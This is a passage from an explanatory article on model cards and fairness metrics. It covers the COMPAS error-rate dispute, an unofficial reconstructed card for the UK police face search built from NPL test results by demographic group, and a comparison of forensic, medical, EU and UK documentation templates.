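| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its case on the two middle rows. Among people who were not rearrested, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have received a medium or high score. Among people who were rearrested, white defendants were much more likely to have received a low score.

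Northpointe responded with a 37-page critique accusing the reporters of neglecting the base rate. It based its defence on the last row, where a medium or high score meant about the same chance of rearrest for both groups. An earlier study by the company had also found that the program ranked defendants similarly well in both groups. Given one defendant who reoffended and one who did not, the program gave the reoffender the higher score 69% of the time when both were white and 67% of the time when both were Black.

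In its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, ProPublica replied that its statistical model had accounted for different rates of reoffending. The model also adjusted for age, sex and criminal history, and ProPublica estimated that Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a medium or high score.

Northpointe and ProPublica could both be right about their own figures. By Chouldechova's identity, a tool with equal PPVs must have unequal error rates of some kind when the base rates are 51% and 39%. Northpointe measured how often high scores are right, which matters to a judge who sees one. ProPublica measured how often people who do not reoffend are labelled dangerous anyway, which matters to a defendant who will not reoffend.

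The identity makes some imbalance unavoidable, but it does not determine how large the imbalance is or how it is divided between the two error rates. If COMPAS had missed 28% of white reoffenders, as it did with Black reoffenders, and kept its PPV of 59%, the false positive rate for white defendants would have been 32% instead of 23%.

A stricter threshold would not have settled the argument either. When ProPublica counted only high scores as positive, the false positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, but the ratio between them grew from about two to about three. The cost estimates that Chouldechova cites support a lower threshold instead. However, 31% of the defendants COMPAS rated low risk were rearrested, so taking their 6% threshold literally would mean treating the average low-risk defendant as high risk. This suggests that the estimates give very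 little weight to a defendant's liberty.

ProPublica's data were also flawed because they left out people with less than two years of follow-up who had not reoffended, but included those who had. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that correcting this lowered the overall rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2% and hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds, but the PPV was too high. If the error rates stayed exactly the same, the PPV for all defendants together would fall from 61% to about 52%.

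A deeper objection is that arrests are not the same as crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that nobody has reliable data on who commits crimes, so a higher arrest rate can't establish that Black defendants reoffend more. They conclude that models like COMPAS amplify the racial bias in the data, and that correcting for it need not reduce the kind of accuracy that matters. If police catch one group's offenders more often, every figure in the table is affected, including those ProPublica relied on. But without reliable data on crimes, it is also hard to show that the true rates are equal. A card for such a tool should therefore call its outcome "rearrest" rather than "reoffending".

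### Separate thresholds for each group

One response is to give each group its own threshold. In the earlier example of two groups of 1,000, a developer could raise the threshold for the first group until its false positive rate also fell to 0.20. Suppose the tool then missed half of that group's actual positives instead of 30%. It would wrongly flag 133 fewer people and miss 100 more actual positives. Its positive calls would be right 71% of the time in the first group and 60% in the second. The groups would have equal false positive rates, but their miss rates and the accuracy of their positive calls would then differ.

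*Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) gives the main argument against setting different thresholds for different groups: two people with the same score would receive different decisions because of their group. The cost rule supports this objection. If a score is well calibrated for everyone and a given error is equally harmful whoever suffers it, the best threshold is the same for every group. A developer who sets different thresholds is then in effect treating the same error as worse for one group than another. The paper accepts that a policy goal such as wider access to education may sometimes justify this. It also notes that a tool can treat similar people alike and still be unfair, since a tool that gave everyone the same answer would meet that standard.

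The argument for separate thresholds is much stronger when the same score corresponds to different levels of risk in different groups. In ProPublica's data, 61.2% of men rated high risk reoffended within two years, but only 47.5% of women with that rating did. With a single threshold on the score, women were therefore rated high risk at a lower actual risk than men. A higher cut-off for women, or a recalibrated score, would correct this. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

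Face recognition also presents a practical obstacle because the software would have to be given a stranger's group or predict it before selecting the threshold. A wrong prediction would lead it to apply the wrong threshold.

A classifier may in effect apply different thresholds to different groups even if nobody sets them explicitly. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of decisions, the best compromises between a decision-maker's interests and group fairness are all group-specific thresholds on the predicted probability. A machine-learning method that gets close to the best compromise will therefore tend to make the same decisions as those thresholds would, even if nobody gives it the group label. The proof covers only fairness measured by a single score, not cases where people want several kinds of fairness at once.

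The result is awkward for the law, which often treats open use of a protected trait differently from reaching a similar outcome by other means. US law distinguishes disparate treatment, treating people differently because of a trait such as race, from disparate impact, where a neutral rule harms one group disproportionately. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) warns that computer scientists often oversimplify disparate treatment by equating it with any use of a protected variable. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) says that disparate treatment requires intent to discriminate, while direct discrimination in EU law depends on the grounds for a decision and so could cover more algorithms.

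An explicit threshold for each race is open to legal challenge under either test, because someone chose it deliberately and based it on race. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 expressly forbids using different cut-off scores by race or sex in employment tests. Some legal scholars argue instead that the law should dismantle hierarchies between groups, even if this means considering race openly. A developer who uses group thresholds, or trains a model to equalize error rates, should say so in the card and report each group's results with and without the adjustment.

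## A worked card for the UK police face search

British police who have a picture of an unknown suspect can search for the face in the Police National Database, which holds photographs taken of people in custody. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the national measurement institute, to test the search software. NPL's report, dated October 2025, contains most of what a model card needs, though it isn't laid out as one.

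The card below arranges NPL's results and some Home Office statements under Mitchell and colleagues' headings. It is an unofficial reconstruction that has not been approved by the Home Office, the police or the software's developer.

### Model details and intended use

> **Model details:** Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID, version 5.5, is a commercial program that ranks stored photographs by their similarity to a new one. The Home Office buys it for all UK police forces. In December 2025 it was in use, with a replacement planned. **Intended use:** Trained police operators search about 19 million custody photographs for an unknown person seen on CCTV, a phone, a dashcam, a doorbell camera or social media. The program returns candidates, an operator compares the faces, and an investigating officer looks for other evidence. **Out of scope:** treating a candidate as an identification, or arresting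 anyone because of a match alone.

Most of this comes from the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test, which reports around 25,000 searches a month. The *Summary* describes search results as intelligence rather than evidence, and requires officers to corroborate a match before acting on it. The card therefore explicitly excludes acting on an uncorroborated match.

The status line needs a date because the software is due to change. *Facial recognition technology tests* (2025), the Home Office web page that carries NPL's reports, describes Cognitec's algorithm as the current one and Idemia's as intended for a new national service. Police were due to start operational tests of Idemia's algorithm in early 2026. The Home Office does not appear to have announced a switch since, so on the public record the national search still uses Cognitec's. A defence lawyer with a match from 2026 should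 ask which algorithm produced it.

### Factors and test data

The relevant factors are ethnicity, sex and age; sharpness, lighting, head angle and covered faces; the years between photographs; and the size and make-up of the database. The factors reported are ethnicity, sex, the two combined, and age. The evaluation data are photographs of 401 volunteers, taken in 2022 and searched against about 180,000 custody photographs. The test report does not describe the training data.

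The volunteers were the people who walked past police cameras in Mansfield's test of live face recognition. They were actors and extras from agencies, plus teenagers from the police cadets. Each one described their own ethnicity and sat for a custody-style photograph. The testers also photographed them with an ordinary camera and with a phone, as an officer might in the street, and the volunteers took selfies.

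NPL then ran two sets of searches. In 3,513 searches, the volunteer's custody-style photograph was in the database, and the program should have found it. In another 3,914, the testers removed that photograph, so any candidate the program returned was wrong. The rest of the database consisted of real Metropolitan Police custody photographs, about 30,000 each of Asian, Black and white women and men.

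The two lists of factors differ most on image quality. Nearly all the test photographs were sharp, with the whole face visible, the eyes open and about 200 pixels between them. Apart from the selfies, they showed the face from the front. The card's intended use includes stills from CCTV and doorbell cameras, which often meet none of those conditions. All the volunteers' photographs date from the 2022 collection, while a custody picture may be many years old. NPL warns that scores can shift with image quality and that the threshold may then need adjusting, so its figures are best read as performance on good photographs.

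The testers also marked the eye positions by hand in 28 photographs where the first result looked odd, and reran some of those searches. This is realistic because police operators can do the same, but an operator doesn't know the right answer and may not notice that a result is odd.

The police database is more than 100 times larger than the test database, and unlike the test database, it is unlikely to have an even ethnic mix. In arrest figures that NPL quotes, white women outnumber Black women 13 to 1. If the custody photographs have a similar mix, a search for a white woman runs through 13 times as many potential lookalikes as a search for a Black woman. The gap between the two groups in false positives per search would then be smaller than the one NPL measured. But each Black woman on file would still face the same risk of a false match whenever police search for another Black woman.

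### Metrics and threshold

The metrics are the share of searches that find the right person when that person is in the database, and the share that return at least one false candidate when the person is not. The Home Office's summary does not state the decision threshold.

| Threshold | Searches with a false candidate | Right person found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 32.6% | 99.8% |
| 0.75 | 13.1% | 99.5% |
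| 0.80 | 2.7% | 99.0% |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 97.4% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 91.9% |

With no threshold, the right person ranked first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, or 99.9%. A supplier could truthfully advertise that figure, even though without a threshold every search for someone who is not in the database returns false candidates.

The missing threshold is the most serious gap in the card, because the false positive rate in the table ranges from zero to a third of searches depending on the threshold. The Home Office states that at the setting police use, the program returned a match in over 99% of the searches where one existed. NPL measured 97.4% at a threshold of 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.80, so the police setting must be about 0.80 or lower. At that setting, at least 2.7% of searches for absent people would have returned a false candidate on the test photographs. The Home Office's summary omits this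 figure.

The rate is probably much higher in real use. If the other 19 million photographs produced false candidates as often as the 180,000 in the test, a threshold of 0.80 would return nearly three per search on average. That is a rough guess because the two sets differ in ethnic mix and image quality, but it shows that the 2.7% is a poor guide to an ordinary search.

### Results by group

The card's quantitative analyses come directly from NPL's tables. No group had any false positives at a threshold of 0.90, so the table's false positive figures start at 0.85.

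| Group (volunteers) | Found at 0.90 | False positives at 0.85 | At 0.80 | At 0.75 | At 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (401) | 91.9% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |
| Women (203) | 92.9% | 0.4% | 3.8% | 18.7% | 41.7% |
| Men (198) | 90.8% | 0.1% | 1.5% | 7.3% | 23.2% |
| Asian (98) | 97.9% | 0.2% | 4.0% | 18.6% | 43.7% |
| Black (111) | 86.9% | 0.6% | 5.5% | 23.7% | 51.0% |
| White (168) | 91.3% | 0.0% | 0.04% | 2.4% | 11.6% |
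| Asian women (53) | 96.9% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Asian men (45) | 99.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| Black women (60) | 90.1% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men (51) | 83.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| White women (82) | 92.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men (86) | 90.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |

At 0.80, false candidates appeared in close to zero percent of searches for white volunteers and in 4% to 5.5% of searches for Asian and Black volunteers. The top row shows only the overall rate of 2.7%, so a buyer who read no further would miss this difference.

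Splitting the results by ethnicity alone is still misleading. The 5.5% rate for Black volunteers averages 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men, so it understates the women's rate by almost half and is about 14 times the men's. Splitting by sex alone suggests that women generally have the higher rate, but among Asian volunteers men had the higher rate at the 0.80 threshold, though that difference could easily be chance. Only the rows that split by both ethnicity and sex show that the problem at this threshold is concentrated among Black women.

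The two kinds of error also affect different people. At 0.90, the program missed Black men most often, finding 83% of them against 90.1% of Black women. It found a smaller share of Black volunteers than of white ones, a difference NPL calls statistically significant (p = 0.033). NPL judged a correction for multiple comparisons unnecessary and made none. With three ethnic groups there are three pairs to compare, and the Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.017, so this gap is less certain than the gap in false positives.

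The false positive rate also varied with age. At 0.80, it was 5.2% for volunteers aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41. NPL doesn't combine age with ethnicity, so the card can't show whether young Black women had an even higher rate. The card also has no separate results for the 24 volunteers of mixed or other ethnicity.

### How much sixty women can show

The 9.9% comes from 60 Black women. At the average of nearly ten photographs each, they account for roughly 590 searches, of which about 58 returned a false candidate. These searches are far from independent. Six women whose photographs always matched a stranger could produce the whole rate, and NPL's tables don't show how many of the 60 women had a search that returned a false candidate.

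NPL gives a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, about twice what 590 independent searches would produce, so it evidently allowed for the repeated faces. The usual rough interval of two standard errors either way runs from about 5% to 15%. Even the lower end is far above the 0.4% for Black men, so the gap is hard to explain by chance, although its size is uncertain. The interval also doesn't account for how the women were recruited, and extras and cadets may not resemble the people police search for.

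The lowest rate in the comparison is even less reliable, because 0.04% for white volunteers amounts to a single false match in roughly 1,640 searches. Dividing 5.5% by 0.04% gives a ratio of nearly 140 between Black and white volunteers, but one more false match on a white face would have cut it to about 70. The results at lower thresholds are a better guide because they involve many more errors. At a threshold of 0.75, the rate for Black volunteers was 23.7%, about ten times the 2.4% for white volunteers.

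### Who ends up on the list

> Ethical considerations: A false candidate is a person with a custody photograph who may become a suspect in a crime they had nothing to do with. In the test, searches for Black women produced the most false candidates. Operators are meant to reject false candidates, but the test did not measure how often they do.

In live face recognition, a false match affects the person walking past the camera, but in a database search it harms the stranger whose old photograph the program returns, not the person in the crime-scene picture. NPL therefore also counted the false candidates by demographic group and found that most belonged to the same group as the person searched for. It then adjusted the mix of searches to match police arrest figures, in which Black women make up about 1% of arrests and white men 69%.

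The next table converts NPL's percentages into the number of people wrongly placed at the top of the list in 1,000 searches for someone who is not in the database.

| | Black women | White men |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for this group | 10 | 690 |
| Wrongly ranked first, no threshold | 40 | 470 |
| Wrongly ranked first, threshold 0.70 | about 12 | about 38 |

A threshold cuts the number of white men wrongly listed more than twelvefold, but the number of Black women only about threefold. Black women's share of all false candidates therefore rises from 4% to 9%, even though fewer of them would be wrongly listed. The shares alone might suggest that the threshold made things worse for them. The even mix of groups in NPL's test database probably inflates the numbers for Black women, who are likely to be much rarer in the real database.

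NPL concludes from such calculations that who the police search for can affect the balance of candidates more than the algorithm's bias does, and its figures support this. With equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women made up 37% of the false candidates at 0.70, compared with 9% with the arrest mix. But the algorithm's contribution is still large, and buying different software can change that contribution, though not the pattern of arrests.

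### Three ways to count as equitable

NPL considers a system equitable if its performance doesn't vary between groups, or if the variation is not statistically significant or is inconsequential for the people affected in real use.

Whether the first condition holds depends on which error is measured. At a threshold of 0.90, Cognitec's false positive rate was zero for every group, but the share of people found ranged from 83% to 99% across groups. NPL gives missed matches less weight on the grounds that they hardly affect the person in the picture, though they may well matter to the victim of the crime.

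A small study can easily meet the second condition. At a threshold of 0.85, about seven searches for Black women returned a false candidate and no search for a white volunteer did. NPL judged the variation at this threshold too small to be assessed as significant, so the program would count as equitable on false positives. If the study had included 600 Black women instead of 60, the program might well have failed the condition with the same rates.

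The third condition addresses the right question, but assessing it requires evidence from outside the test. A false candidate may be inconsequential if an operator always rejects it. The Home Office relies on operators as the main safeguard, but NPL explicitly left them out of its evaluation. NPL gives no overall verdict on Cognitec, and it would be hard to reach one from these results without knowing the threshold police use.

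The last field of the card follows from these gaps:

> Caveats and recommendations: These results come from good photographs and a small, evenly mixed database. Further tests should use casework-quality images of people whose identity is known, search a copy of the full database, include many more Black women, and assess the operators as well as the software. The Home Office should publish the operating threshold and record every change to it with the reason.

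### The replacement algorithm

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) repeats the test on the planned replacement with the same volunteers and photographs, so the two results can be compared directly. Idemia's program ranked the right person first in all 3,513 searches. Its scores use a different scale, on which the lowest score for a true match was 3,981 and the highest for a false one was 3,051. Any threshold from 3,052 to 3,981 therefore gave no errors of either kind for any group, and NPL considers the algorithm equitable in that range.

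The two programs are easier to compare at settings where both make mistakes. The table uses thresholds with similar overall false positive rates.

| False positives | Cognitec at 0.80 | Idemia at 2,212 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| White women | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| White men | 0.0% | 1.9% |

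Idemia's errors are spread much more evenly across groups, partly because white volunteers had more of them. Black women still had the highest rate, but NPL did not find the differences between groups significant at this setting. At stricter thresholds, the pattern of missed matches was the opposite of Cognitec's. With the threshold at 7,727, Idemia's program found 95.3% of Black men and 90.2% of Black women. A group's error rate therefore depends partly on the software, so a police force can't assume that a new program will miss the same group most often as its old one did.

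The result for Idemia is strong evidence that its program is better than Cognitec's on good photographs. It is much weaker evidence that police can search the national database without errors, for several reasons:

- NPL found the error-free range by looking at the scores. A new set of faces could easily include a false match above 3,051 or a true match below 3,981.
- No errors among 60 Black women is compatible with a program that produces false matches for up to 5% of Black women, by the rule of three.
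- Even if all 3,914 searches for absent people had been independent, the true false positive rate could be as high as 0.08%. In a database 100 times larger, that could mean a false candidate in about one search in twelve.
- A blurred or angled picture of the right person may score below 3,981, and an operator who lowers the threshold to find such people would move towards the range where the groups differ.
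- The false positive results leave out one pair of identical twins, whose scores against each other were in the range typical of true matches.

The Home Office says the new algorithm "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation". This was true in the test, but whether police can keep to such a setting depends on how their real images score, which the operational trial was supposed to show.

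The evidence is better for another use NPL mentions, in which an officer photographs someone in the street and runs the search immediately. These pictures are usually good, the officer can retake a blurred one, and 1,135 of the test photographs were made to resemble them. But a false match would matter more, because the officer is with the person it affects.

### What happened to the threshold

Police knew about the bias more than a year before the public did. Internal documents cited in Wilding and Boffey's report on police lobbying show that police leaders learned of NPL's findings in September 2024, and that the National Police Chiefs' Council responded by raising the threshold enough to greatly reduce the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

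The forces had good reason to worry about losing suspects, but the drop from 56% to 14% does not show how many they lost. Some of the missing matches would have been correct, and others would have been of the wrong person. In NPL's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removed about 7% of the true matches and all of the false ones. The share of true matches lost would probably be greater with CCTV stills, where the right person tends to score lower. The forces could have measured the loss on a sample of old cases with known outcomes.

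The Home Office published both NPL reports on 4 December 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and police bodies. Deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called this "disappointing" in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The ICO would have learned of the bias in 2024 from a published card with a dated entry for each change of threshold.

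In its summary, the Home Office wrote that the program was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". That sentence refers to the setting police ordinarily use. The Home Office stressed that trained operators and investigators had always checked the candidates, and that police had reissued their guidance. It also asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services to examine how forces use the search.

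The inspectorate's November 2026 report casts doubt on that safeguard. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a summary by a company that sells face comparison software, reports that some officers relied too heavily on possible matches without enough other checks. Police did not always record their searches, so a person could become a suspect without any record of why. Forces had also kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, so people who should no longer be in the database could be falsely matched.

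According to CaraComp, the inspectors counted 291,341 searches of this kind in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. That figure includes both right and wrong candidates, so it doesn't measure accuracy. It is far above the 14% under the stricter threshold, which suggests that police were still searching at a permissive setting, although the two figures may not cover the same systems.

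The government announced plans for new legislation on 4 November 2026, after a consultation that opened on the day NPL's reports came out. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes specific powers and duties for police and other public bodies that use face recognition and similar technologies. A new independent body would take over the work of the existing overseers and have powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. Such a regulator could require police to publish their thresholds and test results, but the government has so far said only that it intends to introduce the framework.

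## Forensic, medical and legal versions of the template

The card for the UK police face search listed no decision threshold because the Home Office had not published one. The nine sections that Mitchell and colleagues proposed are only suggestions. Forensic, medical and legal organizations have since written their own versions of the template, and some governments have made parts of it compulsory. These versions differ most in what information a developer may leave out.

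### The Digital Forensics Model Card

Digital forensics is the recovery and analysis of evidence from computers, phones, networks and online accounts. Di Maio (2025), in *Forensics Model Cards Generator, V1*, proposed a card for AI tools that do this work, along with a free web form for producing one. The form has six sections:

1. identification, including the card's number, version and owner;
2. the case under investigation and the hypothesis the investigator is testing;
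3. the branch of forensics and the type of reasoning;
4. types of bias and error, and their causes;
5. general elements such as the algorithm, the evaluation approach and the degree of confidence;
6. sixteen kinds of data processing, from reading raw data to flagging content with AI.

A model card normally describes a tool across all its cases, but the second section covers a single case, so an investigator would have to fill in a new card for each investigation. The section provides a place to explain why the tool suits that case, which Swofford and colleagues want and the original template lacks.

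The W3C AI Knowledge Representation Community Group, which Di Maio chairs, published a revised version in 2026. This is a community group's draft, not a standard issued by W3C, the consortium that sets technical standards for the web. The draft drops the case statement, the hypothesis and the degree of confidence. It also makes some fields compulsory, whereas every field in the 2025 form was optional.

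| Part of the card | Compulsory | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Name, version, developer, date | Contact |
| Descriptors | Usage context, forensic domain, type of reasoning, type and cause of bias, type and cause of error | |
| Process stages | Whether the tool takes part in each of 12 stages | What it does at each stage |
| Free text | What the model does and what it is for | Test results, test data, training data, known weaknesses, uses to avoid, ethics, admissibility in court, practical advice |

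Developers "should" fill in the optional fields when they have the information, but a card without them still conforms.

The seven descriptors use controlled vocabularies, which are fixed lists of permitted answers. The error list includes false positives, false negatives, mistakes about time, wrong links between pieces of evidence, and hallucination, where a model makes up a plausible result. Fixed terms make cards searchable, so a laboratory could find every tool whose developer reports timestamp errors. The error list has no entry for "none", so developers must report at least one kind of error.

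The vocabularies need more work, however. Each field takes only one value, whereas the 2025 form let users tick several boxes. Almost every two-way classifier produces both false positives and false negatives, so the accurate answer is "multiple", which doesn't tell the reader which errors to expect. A developer who answers "none-identified" for bias must still choose a cause of bias, and the nearest answer is "unknown". Developers may also add their own terms, which makes the lists more flexible but the cards harder to compare.

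The 12 process stages are the draft's best addition. They come from Christopher Hargreaves, Alex Nelson and Eoghan Casey, who broke forensic software down into steps to find where errors enter and how they spread. The stages run from identifying and acquiring the data, through checking it, reading the file system, extracting and recovering files, analysing timestamps, searching, linking evidence and classifying it, to reconstructing events and reporting. Suppose a program correctly classifies a photograph on a phone, but an earlier step reads its timestamp in the wrong time zone. The reconstruction may then place the suspect at the scene an hour too early. An error rate for the classifier alone would not include this failure. If four stages each independently introduced an error into 2% of files, about 8% of files would contain at least one.

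The draft has no field for an error rate at each stage, though, and does not require any error rate. A conforming card for the Cognitec program could give its name and version, classify it under "image-forensics" with "inductive" reasoning, and list "algorithmic-bias" and "false-positive", both with the cause "unknown". A reader would learn that the program is biased and produces false positives, but not how much more often it returned a false candidate in searches for Black women than for Black men.

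Every part of Mitchell and colleagues' template is voluntary, but it has a section for results by group and by combination of groups, with prompts for thresholds and confidence intervals. The forensic draft has no separate field for any of these. Its optional performance field mentions false positive and false negative rates, and a conscientious developer could add the rest there. But it makes little sense to require developers to state the type of reasoning, which will be "inductive" for nearly every trained classifier, while leaving the test results optional.

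Di Maio acknowledges that optional fields may leave cards incomplete and that few developers may adopt the format without a mandate or an incentive. The format also covers only digital evidence, so a developer of fingerprint or DNA software would have to invent a category.

### Medical cards

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on medical devices that use AI, with an example model card in an appendix. Manufacturers can choose to include such a card in a device's labelling. The FDA also recommends, but doesn't legally require, reporting performance with confidence intervals and for relevant subgroups of patients. FDA reviewers examine the evidence for many of these devices before they go on sale, but no federal agency does the same for forensic software before an American laboratory buys it.

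The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include hospitals and technology companies, publishes a voluntary card modelled on a food label. The developer describes the intended patients and users, known risks and unsuitable settings, then reports results under headings for usefulness, fairness and safety. The fairness heading makes missing group results easier to notice, but the developer still chooses the fairness measure. According to the California Department of Justice (2026), 36 health systems have used CHAI's card.

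The strictest American requirement applied to software for electronic health records. Hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, and the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets the certification criteria. From January 2025, developers whose certified products included a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give users 31 "source attributes". The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls this the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in such products.

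The attributes included who developed and funded the tool, its intended patients and users, its unsuitable uses, the training data, and measures of validity and fairness. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) also lists how often the developer checks validity and fairness after release, and how the tool performs on local data. Local performance matters because a sepsis alert tested in one hospital may do worse in another.

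Even these rules left developers a lot of freedom. The law firm Hooper Lundy notes that ONC chose not to prescribe baselines, measures or thresholds, so a developer had to report on fairness but could decide how to measure it. The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health technology association, lists outside validation results as something to report when available, so a tool that nobody had independently tested could still comply.

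### Why the US is dropping source attributes

The requirement is still formally in force in early December 2026, but the rule removing it takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's audit office. ONC had proposed cutting 34 of its 60 certification criteria and in the end cut 14. It still removed this requirement, although, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a large majority of the public comments opposed the removal.

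In a letter to the department, the California Attorney General lists and disputes ONC's four reasons for removing the rule. ONC argued that most clinicians lack the time or training to use the attributes, that the expected benefits had not appeared, that other healthcare technology companies faced no such rule, and that removing it would encourage innovation.

The first reason is partly convincing. ONC wrote that there was no public evidence of "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" having opened, recorded or changed a source attribute. But hospitals don't normally publish how often staff open a particular screen, and ONC proposed the removal less than a year after the requirement took effect. Critics also argued that the main readers had always been the committees that decide which tools a hospital buys, not clinicians at the bedside.

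The critics have little evidence that those committees used the information either. California cites a CHAI survey with over 150 responses, in which about 90% rated transparency as important. CHAI's members are likely to favour transparency, and people can value a document without reading it. The state's own inquiry, which began in 2022, is stronger evidence that hospitals needed the information. Many hospitals reported relying on vendors' assurances that tools were unbiased, and they generally could not see how the tools had been built. This shows that hospitals lacked the information, but not that source attributes supplied it in a usable form.

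ONC was right that the rule was uneven, since it covered a predictive tool in certified software but not a similar one that a hospital bought elsewhere. But that could equally be a reason to extend the rule. The savings are also hard to attribute, because the $1.55 billion estimate that Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* covers every change in HTI-5.

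ONC also argued that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. But Nonalgorithmic argues that many of these tools fall outside the FDA's device review, which leaves only the discrimination rule.

One of California's examples is a widely used program that selected patients for extra care by predicting their healthcare costs. Black patients had less access to care and so cost less than equally sick white patients, which led the program to underestimate their needs. Testing how well it predicted costs for each group could have missed the problem, because cost was the wrong thing to predict. A good card therefore needs to tell the reader what outcome the developer measured, such as arrests in the case of COMPAS.

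Monitoring can reveal other problems that a developer's card can't. In Medicare's trial of AI-assisted approval of treatments, the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. If the reviewers left the AI's approvals alone, they approved 58% of the requests it had not approved (22 of every 38). These figures became public only after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

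From 28 December, a hospital that wants the source attributes will have to require them in its contracts. A police force or forensic laboratory can do the same when it buys software, and for most American laboratories a contract is the only way to make a developer complete a model card.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires documentation for "high-risk" systems. These include remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face from CCTV, and tools that police use to evaluate the reliability of evidence. It is less clear whether the requirement covers DNA mixture software, which calculates how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. That may not count as evaluating reliability, and some programs may not meet the Act's definition of AI.

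Article 11 requires the provider, usually the developer, to prepare technical documentation before putting a system on the market. Annex IV lists the contents, which include the intended purpose, the version, the training data, the test data and methods, the measures of accuracy, and test reports signed and dated by the people responsible. The provider must also explain why the chosen measures are appropriate. The documentation is for regulators, who can demand to see it. The provider does not have to publish it.

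The organization using the system gets a shorter document, the instructions for use. Under Articles 13 and 15, these must state the system's accuracy, how the provider measured it, and the foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. The provider of a face search system would therefore have to tell a police force using it if blurred images made it less accurate.

The Act is weaker on the details that matter most for a classifier. Annex IV covers accuracy for specific groups of people, but only where applicable to the system, and Article 13 requires group results in the instructions only "when appropriate". Neither expressly requires providers to report a decision threshold or a confidence interval. A regulator could reasonably argue that an accuracy figure is meaningless without a threshold, but a provider could claim that one overall percentage is enough to comply. Technical standards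 are supposed to supply more detail, but European standards bodies have been slow to produce them.

That delay has affected the timetable. The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties to police and similar uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The current amended text gives the date in force. The 2024 text gives public authorities longer, until 2 August 2030, to bring systems already in use into line, so a police force could use an undocumented tool for years.

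### UK transparency records and a card for legal software

Under Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, the public body that uses a tool completes the record, not the developer. Each record has a short summary for the public and a longer part on the tool's purpose, supplier, data, performance and risks. The government made these records compulsory for its departments in 2024, with some exemptions, but police forces publish them voluntarily. Hampshire and Thames Valley Police published one for a tool that assesses the risk of domestic abuse.

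The record is strongest on the people around the tool. The body explains how staff use the output, what training they have, who makes the final decision and how someone can appeal. The original model card has no such fields, and they would be useful for the national face search, where the Home Office relies on operators to reject false candidates. But these fields describe human review and don't measure how well it works. The form also lets the body choose which performance figures to give, and it has no separate fields for error rates by group, the threshold or uncertainty.

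Free Law Project, an American non-profit that publishes court records, has a *Model Card Template* for legal software, such as a tool that sorts entries in a court's case log. The template has useful fields for failure analysis, label documentation, version history and the circumstances that should trigger a new test. It has no separate fields for group results, thresholds or uncertainty, although an error in sorting court records is usually easier to correct than a wrongful arrest.

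### The templates compared

| Template | Who completes it | Is it compulsory? | Test data and performance | Results by group | Decision threshold | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model card | Developer | No | Suggested | Suggested | Suggested | Suggested |
| Digital Forensics Model Card, 2026 draft | Not specified | No | Optional | No field | No field | No field |
| FDA draft guidance | Manufacturer | No | Recommended | Recommended | Left to manufacturer | Recommended |
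| CHAI card | Developer | No | Included | Under fairness | Left to developer | Left to developer |
| US source attributes | Developer of certified software | Until 28 December 2026 | Required, outside tests only if available | Fairness measure required, developer chooses it | Not specified | Not specified |
| EU AI Act | Provider | Yes, once the duties apply | Required | Where applicable | Not specified | Not specified |
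| UK transparency record | Public body using the tool | For departments, not police | Included | No separate field | No separate field | No separate field |
| Free Law Project | Model's owner | No | Included | No field | No field | No field |

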